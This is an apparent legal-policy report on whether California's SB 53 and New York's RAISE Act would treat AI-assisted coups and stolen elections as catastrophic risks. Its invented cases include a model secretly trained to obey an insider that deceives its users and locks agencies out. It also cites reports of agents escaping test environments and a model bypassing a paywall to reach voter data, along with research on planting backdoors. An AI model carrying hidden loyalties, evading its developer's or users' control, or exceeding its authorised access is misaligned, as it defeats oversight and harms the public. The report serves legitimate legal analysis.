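That goes too far, because a state normally keeps its property when its rulers change, even unlawfully. A 1923 arbitration shows where the line might be. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and ruled for about two and a half years. After he fell, the restored government tried to cancel his regime's obligations to British companies. The arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, decided that Tinoco had run a real government whose acts could bind the state. But Taft rejected a bank's claim for money it had paid out knowing that Tinoco and his brother would use it for themselves.

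The same distinction would work for the property test. If usurpers keep paying teachers and pensions from the treasury, the state has not obviously lost anything, but it has if they move the money to private accounts. Such theft is the clearest way for a bloodless coup to cause more than a billion dollars in lost property. General Sani Abacha took power in Nigeria without bloodshed in November 1993, and Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, later estimated that he stole between $2 billion and $5 billion. But he took the money over nearly five years, so a developer would reply that the loss did not come from a single incident.

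New rulers who replace the directors of a state company, such as a national oil company, change who runs it, but the state still owns it. If they give its shares to their allies, the state loses property.

Databases are harder because it isn't clear how to value them. California spent roughly $100 million building VoteCal, its statewide voter database. Rebuilding it from scratch would cost about a tenth of the threshold, and restoring it from a backup much less. If plotters corrupted the database to change an election, the cost of repair would be a tiny part of the harm, but it is the part most easily described as property damage.

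The instruction to read SB 53 liberally has limits too, because it refers to the act's purposes, and the legislative findings don't mention seizures of power. But the Assembly committee's staff warned that chatbots posing as people could undermine democratic institutions, and they quoted the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks on the risk that people who control powerful systems will use them to suppress dissent. A supporter of the broad reading could cite this as evidence of the act's purpose.

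A developer could answer that legislators had this warning and still chose a definition that counts only casualties and property. I think the developer has the better argument, because a liberal reading can settle doubts about what "property" means, but it is much harder to use one to add a new kind of harm.

### Lost output

The largest economic cost of a coup is usually lost growth. This is a loss of output, the value of what people produce over time, rather than of property, which is what they own at a given moment. If soldiers close a city for a week, its shops and factories lose income but may be undamaged when the soldiers leave.

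Official estimates often combine property damage with other economic losses. In August 2016 Turkey's trade minister put the cost of the failed coup at about $100 billion, a figure that covered aircraft and buildings as well as cancelled foreign orders. Only the losses of aircraft and buildings are clearly damage to property.

Courts in both states already distinguish property damage from purely economic loss in negligence cases. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), local businesses had lost customers after a gas storage site near Los Angeles leaked for months and thousands of residents moved out. California's Supreme Court refused to let the businesses recover purely economic losses. New York's highest court had reached a similar result in 532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center (2001), after a partial building collapse closed nearby streets. Neither case settles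 what the AI laws mean.

The economist Erik Meyersson estimated the effect of coups on economic growth in *Political Man on Horseback* (2016). Countries that have coups often have weak economies already, so comparing them with stable countries would exaggerate the damage. Meyersson instead compared successful coups with failed attempts, reasoning that countries in both groups were at risk and that success depends partly on luck. He also matched countries on their earlier characteristics and followed the same countries over time.

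Successful coups against democratically elected governments reduced growth in income per person by about 1 to 1.3 percentage points a year over the following decade. For coups against autocrats, the effect was unclear and sometimes positive.

The comparison is imperfect because well-organised plotters are more likely to succeed, and because a failed coup can harm an economy by provoking a purge. The shortage of coups in rich democracies is a problem here too, and the study is about military coups, so it provides little direct evidence about stolen elections. Still, the finding that coups against democracies are costly is plausible, and the estimated losses are so large that even a much smaller effect would matter.

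US output is more than $30 trillion a year, so a 1% loss is over $300 billion, more than three hundred times the threshold. If growth were one percentage point lower each year for ten years, output would be about 1% lower than otherwise in the first year, 2% lower in the second, and so on, up to 10% in the tenth. Assuming output would otherwise have stayed at $30 trillion, these shortfalls add up to 55% of a year's output, or about $16.5 trillion.

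Even a brief attempt to seize power can cost billions of dollars. The Bank of Korea estimated in January 2025 that the turmoil after martial law would reduce growth that year by about 0.2 percentage points. In an economy of about $1.9 trillion, that is nearly $4 billion.

If lost output counted as a loss of property, almost any serious attempt to seize power in a large economy would pass the property test. The best argument for counting it is that a contract is intangible property, so a supplier whose signed order falls through has lost something it owned. But that argument covers only output already under contract, and most future output is not.

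Counting all lost output would also make the threshold almost meaningless. The US economy produces a billion dollars of output in less than twenty minutes, so even the output lost over a long holiday weekend would exceed the threshold. For these reasons, a court would probably exclude lost output, even though it is likely to be the biggest economic loss in a coup against a democracy.

The table applies these readings to losses that a seizure of power might cause. "Counted" means only that the loss goes toward the billion-dollar threshold. The incident would still have to meet the other parts of the definition.

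| Loss | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings, vehicles and equipment destroyed in the takeover | Counted | This is ordinary damage to tangible property |
| Public money moved into private accounts | Counted | Money is property, and the state no longer has it |
| Private land, companies or shares that the new rulers confiscate | Counted | The owners lose the asset itself, so the equity rule doesn't apply |
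| Wiped or corrupted government databases | Arguable | Data can be property, but the measurable damage may be only the cost of repair |
| Public money that usurpers spend on running the state | Arguable | Control has changed, but the state may not have lost anything |
| Control of a state company without a transfer of its shares | Arguable | The state still owns the company |
| Unpaid government bonds | Arguable | A debt is intangible property, but a fall in a bond's price is probably not a loss of it |
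| Jobs and pay of dismissed career officials | Arguable | Courts treat such jobs as property when deciding who deserves a hearing, but perhaps not here |
| Fall in share prices | Not counted | Both laws exclude it |
| Lost output and slower growth | Not counted, on the better reading | Most of it is income that nobody yet owns |
| Elected office | Not counted | Taylor v. Beckham treats office as a public trust, and its salary value would be small anyway |
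| Votes and the right to an honest election | Not counted | They are political rights with no lawful price |

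## One incident, three kinds of conduct and the exclusions

A seizure of power that killed two hundred people or took $5 billion from a treasury would pass the outcome test but could still fall outside the definition, because the harm must also come from a single incident of listed conduct.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk requires casualties or property damage above the threshold, from a single incident that involves weapons help, unsupervised crime or evasion of control. The law firm Davis Polk reads New York's act the same way, and a forum post, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, reads California's this way. Some summaries, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, instead present the casualty and property figures and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives joined by "or". If that were right, a model that escaped its developer's control and did no damage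 would pose a catastrophic risk, as would a model that helped plan any coup likely to kill more than fifty people.

A cleverer argument for a wider reading rests on grammar. The words "arising from a single incident" come right after "property", and courts often apply a closing phrase only to the words just before it. If they did so here, the single-incident requirement and the list of conduct would limit only the property test, and any material risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries would count, however the model contributed. A developer whose model could help plan coups would then have to take the historical death tolls seriously.

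The argument probably fails. In Porto Rico Railway v. Mor (1920), the US Supreme Court held that a closing phrase applies to every item before it if it fits the earlier items as well as the last. Deaths arise from an incident as naturally as property damage does. The narrow reading would also tie murder and biological weapons to property losses alone, which makes little sense.

### What makes an incident single

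Neither state defines "single incident". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies the phrase without defining it. New York could easily fix this, because its new AI office can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act.

The phrase suits an explosion, a poisoning or a hack, and can suit a coup completed overnight. It fits badly when someone takes over a state in steps, as President Kais Saied did in Tunisia over a year. In July 2021 Saied froze parliament and dismissed the prime minister, and in September he announced that he would rule by decree. In February 2022 he dissolved the body that oversaw judges, and in March he dissolved parliament. A referendum that July approved a new constitution that gave the president much more power. Many scholars call this a self-coup.

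The number of incidents matters because harm from separate incidents is not added together. Suppose a president with the same plan provokes six protests over a year, and the police seriously injure ten people at each. The sixty serious injuries would pass the casualty test only if the six protests counted as one incident.

The best argument for treating the year as one incident is that a single plan connects the steps. California criminal law has a loose precedent in People v. Bailey (1961), where the state's Supreme Court treated a series of fraudulently obtained welfare payments as one grand theft because they came from one intention and one plan. But in People v. Whitmer (2014), which involved a string of fraudulent motorcycle sales, the same court held that separate thefts can be separate crimes even if one scheme links them. A plan is also hard to prove, and a president may improvise,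 taking the next step only because nobody resisted the last one.

Insurance law provides another comparison. When two planes hit the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, its leaseholder had cover of about $3.5 billion per "occurrence". Some insurers had agreed to a form that grouped losses from a series of similar causes, and they owed payment for one occurrence. Nine others had terms that left the word undefined, and a New York jury found that they owed payment for two. Two strikes less than twenty minutes apart, under one plan, could therefore count as two events, which suggests that a year of decrees would be hard to treat as one incident.

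A more promising approach is to treat one decisive act by the model as the incident and everything else as its result. The incident has to be single, but the harm can come later, as it would if people died for weeks after one release of a pathogen. If a model corrupted a national vote count in one night, the theft of public money over the following years might "arise from" that incident. But many people would make fresh decisions in between, and the longer the chain, the more easily a developer could argue that those decisions caused the loss.

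The federal computer crime statute lets prosecutors add up losses from "a related course of conduct". The California and New York definition has no such words, which is a fair reason to read "single" strictly.

### Help with weapons

The first item on the list is "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This help counts even if a person directs the model at every step.

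This is the only item that covers a model just for giving a person expert-level help. The list has no equivalent for help with planning a coup, which also takes expertise. The item doesn't cover conventional arms either, so helping a faction choose targets for tanks or armed drones would not count.

Plotters have little use for nuclear or biological weapons, but they might want a gas that knocks out guards. Neither statute defines a chemical weapon. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and it killed more than 120 hostages. If a model gave expert help with a plan to use such a gas on a parliament, its developer would have a strong reason to treat this as a catastrophic risk, even if the plotters hoped to kill nobody.

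### Crimes and cyberattacks without human oversight

The next item covers cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft, but only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. Any one of these forms of human involvement is enough to exclude the conduct.

This condition excludes most seizures of power, because people normally run them. If an officer tells a model to break into the defence ministry's network and watches it work, a human is supervising the attack. The condition does not require the supervisor to be honest or to work for the developer.

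The condition about "meaningful" oversight was probably meant to capture models that act on their own. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described loss of control in similar terms, as models doing harm "without the direct control of a human overseer". "Meaningful" could instead be read to mean oversight that might prevent the crime, so that a plotter's oversight would not count. But criminals never supervise their tools in order to stop the crime, so the condition would then exclude hardly anything.

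The condition becomes easier to meet as plotters delegate more. Suppose a general gives a model a broad goal on Friday, such as silencing the opposition's communications, and does not look at what it did until Monday. If the model chose the targets and carried out the attacks itself, the general arguably provided no meaningful oversight. Having a second AI system monitor the first would not change this, because the oversight has to be human. Oddly, a usurper can keep the model's conduct off the list by supervising it closely.

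The choice of crimes narrows the item further by leaving out insurrection, seditious conspiracy, bribery, kidnapping, unlawful detention and every election offence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) correctly calls the three states' definitions "virtually identical", but its summary lists fraud among the crimes. The enacted Illinois text instead has "theft by false pretense", meaning theft through lies, which covers lying to obtain money but not lying to obtain an office.

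Extortion is the listed crime closest to political coercion, and the two states may treat it differently even though their wording matches. California's definition, in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 518*, includes obtaining "an official act of a public officer" through the wrongful use of force or fear. A model acting without supervision that threatened a county official until she certified a false count would fit this definition well.

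New York's penal law treats extortion as a way of stealing property and has a separate crime of coercion for forcing someone to act against their will. Federal extortion also requires obtaining property. In Sekhar v. United States (2013), an investment manager was accused of threatening to expose a New York official's alleged affair unless the official recommended an investment. The Supreme Court held that this was not extortion under the federal statute because a recommendation is not property that one person can obtain from another. Neither AI law specifies whose definition of extortion applies, but each state's courts would probably start with their own state's.

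The table shows how the item would apply to things a model might do, with no human oversight, during a seizure of power.

| Act by an unsupervised model | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaks into vote-counting software and changes the totals | Listed as a cyberattack | Listed as a cyberattack |
| Threatens an official into certifying a false count | Listed as extortion | Probably not listed, because it is coercion |
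| Moves public money into the plotters' accounts | Listed as theft | Listed as theft |
| Injures protesters with drones | Listed as assault | Listed as assault |
| Bribes an army commander | Not listed | Not listed |
| Persuades voters with false claims about polling places | Not listed | Not listed |
| Holds legislators captive without hurting them | Not listed, unless it hacks the building's locks | Not listed, unless it hacks the building's locks |

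Neither state defines "cyberattack", so the term's scope is uncertain. If an election worker's AI assistant has permission to edit the voter roll and deletes names from it, it has not broken into any system. A court might call the deletion a cyberattack because of the damage, or might call it misuse of authorised access.

### Evading the control of the developer or the user

The last item is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It has no oversight condition, so human involvement does not take conduct off the list. But it does not cover a model that obeys a usurper. If thieves steal a model and it follows their orders, the thieves, not the model, have evaded the developer's control.

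Hidden loyalties are harder to classify. If the chief executive of an AI company secretly has a model trained to obey him over everyone else, and later uses it against the government, it is unclear whose control the model has evaded.

One answer is that the model has evaded the developer's control. The developer is normally the company, which has a board, a safety team and published rules. A model that deceives the board and the safety team to benefit one executive has escaped the company's control in any ordinary sense.

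The reply is that a company acts through its officers, so control by its chief executive is control by the company. Courts make an exception for officers who act against their company, but New York's is narrow. Kirschner v. KPMG (2010) arose from the collapse of Refco, a brokerage whose executives had hidden its losses. The state's highest court ruled that an officer's wrongdoing still counts as the company's unless the officer has totally abandoned its interests. A chief executive who planned to make himself and the company more powerful would not meet that test. Kirschner was about who could sue whom after a fraud, though, and a court might well refuse to extend it to a safety law. The first answer seems better, since a rule meant to reveal dangerous models would otherwise fail when the danger came from the company's own leaders, but the text allows either.

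The case is much clearer when someone else is using the model. If the army buys it and it secretly works for its developer, it is evading its user's control, and the word "or" suggests that evading either party is enough. Openly refusing a request doesn't look like evasion, because the model isn't pretending to obey, though a developer might object that refusals override users too.

The definition may therefore list the conduct in a coup by a company's own leaders, but not if a defence minister ordered the same coup through a model that followed instructions. Even when company leaders carry out the coup, the harm must meet the casualty or dollar threshold.

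### Exclusions

The definition has three exclusions, and SB 53 also has a separate clause on federal contracts.

**Public information.** A risk does not count if it comes from information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Much general advice on seizing power is public. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968), for example, is still easy to buy, so the exclusion would cover a model's summary of it. The exclusion would probably not cover a plan that named the units around a particular capital and when each should move, even if every fact came from public sources, because nobody had published the plan itself. It also applies only to information, so it would not cover a model hacking a ministry.

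**Lawful federal activity.** A self-coup is unlawful by definition, so in principle this exclusion never protects one. But an incumbent will claim to be acting lawfully and will have government lawyers who agree, and courts may take weeks or longer to decide. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, the Supreme Court moved fast and still took almost eight weeks to rule against him. On some questions courts have deferred almost entirely to the president. In Martin v. Mott (1827), the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia.

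A developer has to judge the risk before any of this happens. It could treat a president's future orders as lawful until a court rules otherwise, or consider what a president might do unlawfully with the model. The statutes do not settle which approach is right. The exclusion covers only the federal government, not the lawful acts of governors, state legislatures or foreign governments.

The remaining exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This mostly repeats the main definition, which already requires a material contribution. It would help a developer whose model improved the wording of one phishing email in an election hack that otherwise relied on ordinary malware.

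SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body, under a clause that AGORA reproduces among the closing provisions. While the exclusions remove certain risks from the definition of catastrophic risk, this clause can remove a duty, such as sending California a summary of the risks from internal use, if a contract forbids it.

"Strictly" suggests that the developer must be unable to obey both the contract and the state law. But the clause doesn't require anyone to tell California that such a contract exists, and the contract could be secret. Because federal officials negotiate the terms, the clause also lets one party to a possible self-coup help decide which safety duties apply. A court would be unlikely to enforce a contract to overthrow the constitution, so the more likely problem is a secrecy term, signed for ordinary reasons,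 that keeps a state regulator from learning about a dangerous use.

The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has no such clause. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because federal law can override state law. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the Supreme Court held that state liability rules do not apply to a military contractor when they significantly conflict with federal interests in the contract. A developer in New York would have to win that argument in court instead of relying on a statute, as it could in California.

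### Why a longer list of crimes would not be enough

Adding insurrection, bribery and election fraud to the listed crimes would not by itself cover a bloodless seizure of power whose foreseeable damage stays under a billion dollars, because the seizure would still fall below the harm thresholds.

It would do surprisingly little to cover bloody coups either. New crimes would be listed alongside murder and theft, under the same oversight condition, so a coup that people directed would still not be covered, however many it killed. The next table shows the combinations, assuming in each case that the takeover is one incident and no exclusion applies.

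| Seizure of power | Current law | More crimes listed | More crimes listed, no oversight condition | Loss of self-government added to the outcome test only | All three changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People direct it, with few casualties | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| A model hacks the vote count by itself, with no casualties | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
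| People direct it, and hundreds die | Outside | Outside | Inside | Outside | Inside |

Most of the bloodless takeovers in this report are coups that people run, as in the top row. To cover them, legislators would have to change both the kind of harm that counts and the conduct that counts. Adding the loss of self-government to the outcome test would be enough to cover the autonomous hack in the middle row, because cyberattacks are already on the list of conduct.

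Developers assess risk in advance, so "few casualties" in the table has to mean few foreseeable casualties. If legislators listed insurrection and dropped the oversight condition, a developer would have to consider coup plots with a material chance of killing more than fifty people, including some that would turn out to be bloodless. This group could be sizeable, since about one in nine of the African coups with a known death toll killed more than fifty people. It would include few stolen elections, because the people responsible usually expect no fighting.

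## Three seizures of power tested against the definition

The three cases below are invented, and they omit how anyone would carry them out. Each takes place in the United States, involves a frontier model from a large developer, and causes no deaths or serious injuries. In each, a careful observer would also have expected beforehand that the takeover would happen without bloodshed. This last assumption is necessary because developers judge risk in advance, but it is also the most open to doubt.

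### Case A: an incumbent who stays after losing

Over one term, a president replaces federal officials, mostly by lawful means, with AI systems bought from a private company. The president then loses an election and orders the government to ignore the result. Career officials would have refused in large enough numbers to make the order fail, but the AI systems carry it out, and the winner never takes office.

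Nobody is hurt, so the casualty test fails. The property test probably fails too, because the Treasury's money still goes on running the state.

The single-incident requirement is easier to meet. Replacing the officials takes four years, but the refusal to leave happens at one moment, noon on 20 January, when the Constitution ends the president's term. Political scientists make a similar distinction. Goldsmith defines self-coups as rapid and illegal, which separates them from a leader's gradual accumulation of power. A regulator could treat the refusal as the incident and the earlier hiring as preparation.

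The case most clearly fails the definition's requirement of listed conduct. Staying in office after a term ends is not a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft, so it makes no difference how closely the president supervises the systems.

A lawyer might instead rely on the item about evading control. The user of the government's AI is arguably the government, not the person leading it, and the election winner becomes the government's lawful head at noon on 20 January. On this view, a model that keeps following the loser is evading its user's control. If a court agreed, the definition's list would cover many self-coups. But "evading" is an odd word for a model that does what its operators tell it to do. It is the president who has escaped control, as thieves do when they run a stolen model.

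The exclusion for lawful federal activity covers ordinary orders given before the term ends but not the refusal to leave, so it protects the developer only in part. If the incumbent were a state governor, the exclusion would not apply, but the case would still not meet the definition's harm and conduct requirements.

### Case B: an insider with a loyal model

A senior employee at an AI company secretly trains its new model to serve her. Dozens of federal agencies adopt the model for everyday work. One morning it starts following her instructions instead of theirs, and by evening officials cannot send messages, make payments or open records without her consent.

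Such an insider could easily reach the agencies. *AI Integrity* cites an Ernst & Young finding that 64% of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

The loyalty is harder to build. *AI Integrity* mentions an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. But the largest model in that experiment had only 13 billion parameters, and a backdoor is much simpler than a lasting loyalty. *AI Integrity* judged that models then lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for someone, though they might soon gain both.

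A developer would struggle to call the risk unforeseeable, because the paper lists insiders among the main threats to AI systems, along with nation-states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents. The developer could more plausibly call the risk immaterial, at least until models become capable of such scheming.

Again there are no casualties, but this case comes closer to meeting the property test than the incumbent's does because of the cost of cleaning up. *AI Integrity* opens with a fictional scenario in which Chinese operatives corrupt a coding agent that American firms and agencies rely on. When researchers discover this, the government and industry have to rewrite years of software because they cannot tell safe code from poisoned code. Agencies that had let the insider's model write their software would face the same problem. The federal government spends more than $100 billion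 a year on information technology, so repairs costing about 1% of that would pass a billion dollars.

The developer would reply that most of this software is undamaged and that replacing it is a precaution. That is reasonable, though an agency that cannot trust any of its payment software has lost much of the software's use. Whether the property test is met probably depends on how much of the code the model actually corrupted.

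The takeover meets the remaining parts of the definition with little difficulty. It happens in a day, so it is a single incident even if the preparation took months. The model deceives the agencies that use it and the company that built it, so it evades the control of both. No exclusion applies, because the insider is a private person acting unlawfully.

### Case C: altered voter records

A political operative and a few helpers use AI agents to break into voter registration records. The agents change enough entries to stop thousands of eligible people from voting, and the election goes to the candidate who would have lost. The operative picks the targets and approves each intrusion.

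The intrusions meet neither the casualty threshold nor the property threshold. Officials can restore the records from backups for far less than a billion dollars, and the lost votes are not property. The intrusions are a single incident if the state keeps its records in one database, but they may be thirty if the attacker breaks into thirty county systems over a month. This hardly matters here because the property damage would be too small even if a court added it all together.

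The listed conduct includes a cyberattack only if no one meaningfully oversees it, and the operative oversees this one. The exclusions don't apply, because the model itself breaks into the records.

| Part of the definition | A: incumbent | B: insider | C: voter records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casualties | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Property | Probably not met | Arguable, because of the clean-up | Not met |
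| Single incident | Probably met | Met | Depends on how many systems the agents enter |
| Listed conduct | Not met | Met, because the model evades its users' control | Not met, because the operative supervises |
| Exclusions | Lawful federal activity, until the term ends | None | None |
| Result | Outside | Outside, unless the clean-up passes $1 billion | Outside |
| Weakest link | Listed conduct | Outcome test | Outcome test |

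For each case, we can ask which part of the definition would be hardest to meet by changing the facts slightly. In the voter records case, it is the property damage threshold. The operative could easily stop supervising the agents, but editing a list of names will almost never destroy a billion dollars of property.

### Adding street violence

If the takeover foreseeably led to clashes that killed or seriously injured more than fifty people, each case would pass the outcome test. Only the insider's case would meet the whole definition, because her model was already evading control.

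Her company might argue that the police or the crowd caused the casualties. That argument is weak if the clashes were a predictable response to the takeover, since courts do not usually excuse a defendant because other people reacted as expected.

The incumbent's case doesn't meet the definition if police do the shooting. It does if unsupervised AI-controlled drones attack the crowd, because the model is then committing assault and the attack causes the casualties. In California, but probably not in New York, the case could also meet the definition if unsupervised systems threatened election officials and the threats led to the clashes.

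The voter-records case needs a second change, to intrusions that nobody supervises. Even then, violence might not break out until months later, when voters learned of the fraud. The developer would argue that the casualties arose from the protests rather than from the intrusions.

The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, during a dispute over a transfer of power, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an event passes the thresholds. According to *Capitol Attack* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the attack led to at least seven deaths and to assaults on at least 174 police officers, including 114 from the Capitol Police.

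CNN (2022), citing an earlier report by the same agency, put the number of Capitol Police officers who reported injuries at about 114. If that is right, more than fifty people were injured, but neither source shows how many of the injuries were serious. The attack may well have passed the casualty test under the broad meaning of "serious" in California's battery law, but this is much less likely under New York's Penal Law.

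The financial figures differ even more. GAO put the cost at about $2.7 billion, nearly three times the property threshold, but that total includes policing, investigations and later security needs as well as damage to the building. The Washington Informer reports that the Justice Department put property damage at more than $2.8 million, about 1/360 of the threshold, not counting stolen government property.

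The property test should use the smaller figure, because a government that pays for extra police buys a service and does not lose property in the ordinary sense. A developer that used the larger figure in its risk assessments would treat many disputed elections as possible billion-dollar events, which is more cautious than the definition requires.

### Adding a billion-dollar theft

If nobody is hurt but the takeover includes moving more than a billion dollars from the Treasury into private accounts, the insider's case again meets the definition. Her model takes the money without the agencies' permission, so the evasion of control and the loss of property are part of the same incident.

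In the incumbent's case, theft is on the list of crimes, but a president who orders each transfer is supervising it. To meet the definition, the case needs a second change, such as a president who tells the AI systems to look after his supporters and never checks what they do. This could happen because a president who has replaced thousands of officials with AI systems has also removed most of the people who could have supervised those systems, and one person can't read thousands of payment orders a day.

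The developer might still argue that the payments were lawful federal activity. That defence should fail if the money went to private accounts without legal basis, but it would be stronger if the president had disguised the payments as grants or contracts.

The operative's case needs a second change. If the agents steal the money while he approves each step, the conduct is still not on the list. If the winning candidate takes the money after reaching office, the loss is also only remotely connected to the intrusion, and the developer would say that it arose from the candidate's own later crime.

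In all three cases, as with Abacha's thefts in Nigeria, a developer could also argue that money taken over several years was not lost in a single incident.

### Removing human oversight

If the operative instead gives the agents a goal and leaves them to choose the targets unsupervised, the intrusions are on the list. The case remains outside the definition because the harm is still too small.

Events in 2026 make unsupervised intrusions easy to imagine. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes the journalist Toluse Olorunnipa as saying that swarms of autonomous agents escaped their testing environments that summer and carried out sophisticated hacking attacks.

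An episode in Georgia came closer to elections. Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude accessed voter data there without a human prompting it, and that officials said there had been no foul play. Raw Story's *Horror as rogue AI smashes through paywall to grab voter data* (2026) adds that the model bypassed a paywall and that the data were aggregate vote counts.

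It is unclear whether bypassing a paywall is a cyberattack, but nobody had authorised it, so the episode at least came close to the listed conduct. It fell far short of the outcome test, because reading vote totals does not injure anyone or destroy anything.

Removing oversight has even less effect in the incumbent's case, because the systems aren't committing a listed crime. It makes no difference in the insider's case, because the part of the definition that covers evading control doesn't depend on oversight.

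The next table collects the results. Each row changes one fact in the original cases.

| Changed fact | A: incumbent | B: insider | C: voter records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreseeable street violence with more than fifty casualties | Outside, unless an unsupervised model commits a listed crime that leads to the casualties | Inside | Outside. Arguably inside if nobody supervises the agents |
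| More than $1 billion taken from the Treasury | Outside. Inside if nobody supervises the theft | Inside | Outside. Inside if nobody supervises the agents and they take the money themselves |
| No human oversight | Outside. Also needs a listed crime and enough harm | Outside. Still needs enough harm | Outside. Still needs enough harm |

### How much violence real attempts risk

A critic could object that the original cases are unrealistic, because nobody planning to overturn an election can guarantee that the public will stay calm. Both laws define a risk, so a developer should consider what might happen when people resist. On this reading, the version with street violence doesn't really change the facts, because the original cases already carried that danger.

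Past disputed elections give this reading a good deal of support. Laurent Gbagbo, the president of Ivory Coast, lost an election in November 2010 and refused to leave. About 3,000 people died before his opponents captured him the following April. In Kenya, more than 1,100 people died in the two months after the disputed presidential election of December 2007. The United States also has more guns than people, so a developer could hardly assume that a stolen American election would end without shooting.

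Yahya Jammeh, the president of the Gambia, lost an election in December 2016, rejected the result and left the country in January 2017 after neighbouring states sent troops. Hardly anyone was hurt. De Bruin found that about half of all coup attempts kill nobody.

Some of the worst death tolls, such as Ivory Coast's, also built up over months, so a court might not treat them as the result of a single incident. The evidence therefore supports treating mass casualties as a material risk of many but not all takeovers, especially those that defy an election result.

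The critic's reading matters most in the insider's case. Her model already meets every other part of the definition, so under that reading a material risk of bloodshed is enough. A developer that takes hidden loyalties seriously should therefore probably include them in its assessment of catastrophic risk.

The same reading does not cover the incumbent or the operative. No matter how likely bloodshed is, the incumbent's systems are following orders and the operative is supervising his agents, so neither case involves conduct the definition lists.

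Even in the insider's case, whether her company has a catastrophic risk to manage depends on the violence or theft, not the seizure of power. The company would have one if she used the same model to steal two billion dollars and left the government alone. If she took over the government without stealing the money or doing much damage to the software, the company would have one only if people were likely to be hurt.

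## How the definition narrowed from 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California and New York dropped most of the wording that could have helped their AI laws cover a seizure of power. California's legislature first tried to regulate the most powerful AI models in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, and Wiener returned the next year with SB 53. New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 and replaced it in March 2026.

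The table compares five texts. The 2024 wording comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and New York's earlier wording comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Both use the term "critical harm" where the current laws use "catastrophic risk".

| Text | Casualties | Money | Incident wording | Crimes by the model | Closing clause |
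| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million of damage | No limit to one incident | Any Penal Code crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human oversight | Other grave harms of comparable severity |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property" | No limit to one incident | Any penal law crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with no meaningful human intervention | None |
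| SB 53 as amended 8 July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | None |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | "Single incident" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | None |
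| RAISE Act as rewritten, March 2026 | Same as SB 53 as signed | Same | Same | Same | None |

The definition broadened in two respects. The casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50, although that makes no difference to a takeover that hurts nobody. New York's rewrite added an item on models that evade the control of their developer or user. The 2025 version mentioned evasion only as something for developers to consider when testing for critical harm.

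The new item matters for hidden loyalties, as in the earlier example of an insider who orders her model to lock federal agencies out of their own systems. The 2025 text would not have covered the model's conduct because a human was intervening. The present text covers it, though the harm must still meet the outcome test.

### SB 1047's clause on other grave harms

SB 1047's definition ended with "other grave harms to public safety and security" of "comparable severity" to the harms listed before it. This clause had no casualty or dollar threshold, no list of crimes and no condition about human oversight. A bloodless coup directed entirely by people could have qualified if a court had accepted that losing an elected government is a grave harm to public security and as severe as the listed harms.

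The severity comparison supports including a coup. One of the listed harms was a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage, which is less than 0.2% of California's annual state budget, and few people would consider the end of elected government a smaller loss.

Whether a bloodless coup harms "public safety and security" is less clear. A developer would have argued that it does not, relying on the rule that general words at the end of a list cover only things similar to those before them. In Circuit City v. Adams (2001), the US Supreme Court applied this rule to a law that exempted seamen, railroad employees and "any other class of workers" engaged in commerce, and decided that the last phrase meant only transport workers. Every harm listed before SB 1047's closing clause involves casualties or financial damage. The bill's findings also refer to threats to "public safety and security", with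 weapons of mass destruction and cyber weapons as the examples.

A supporter of the wider reading could argue that the clause measured similarity by severity rather than kind. But even on the narrow reading, the clause would have covered, for example, a coup run by people in which hundreds died, which the other items would often have missed because of their condition about human oversight. A court would therefore not have needed to extend the clause to bloodless events to give it a purpose.

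The narrow reading is probably slightly stronger, but a developer could not safely have relied on it, because SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for repeat offences.

A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an earlier draft already includes the clause "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security". In the comments on the LessWrong post *Guide to SB 1047*, one person argued that courts could easily stretch the phrase for political convenience, while another was confident that judges would keep to the text.

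### Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

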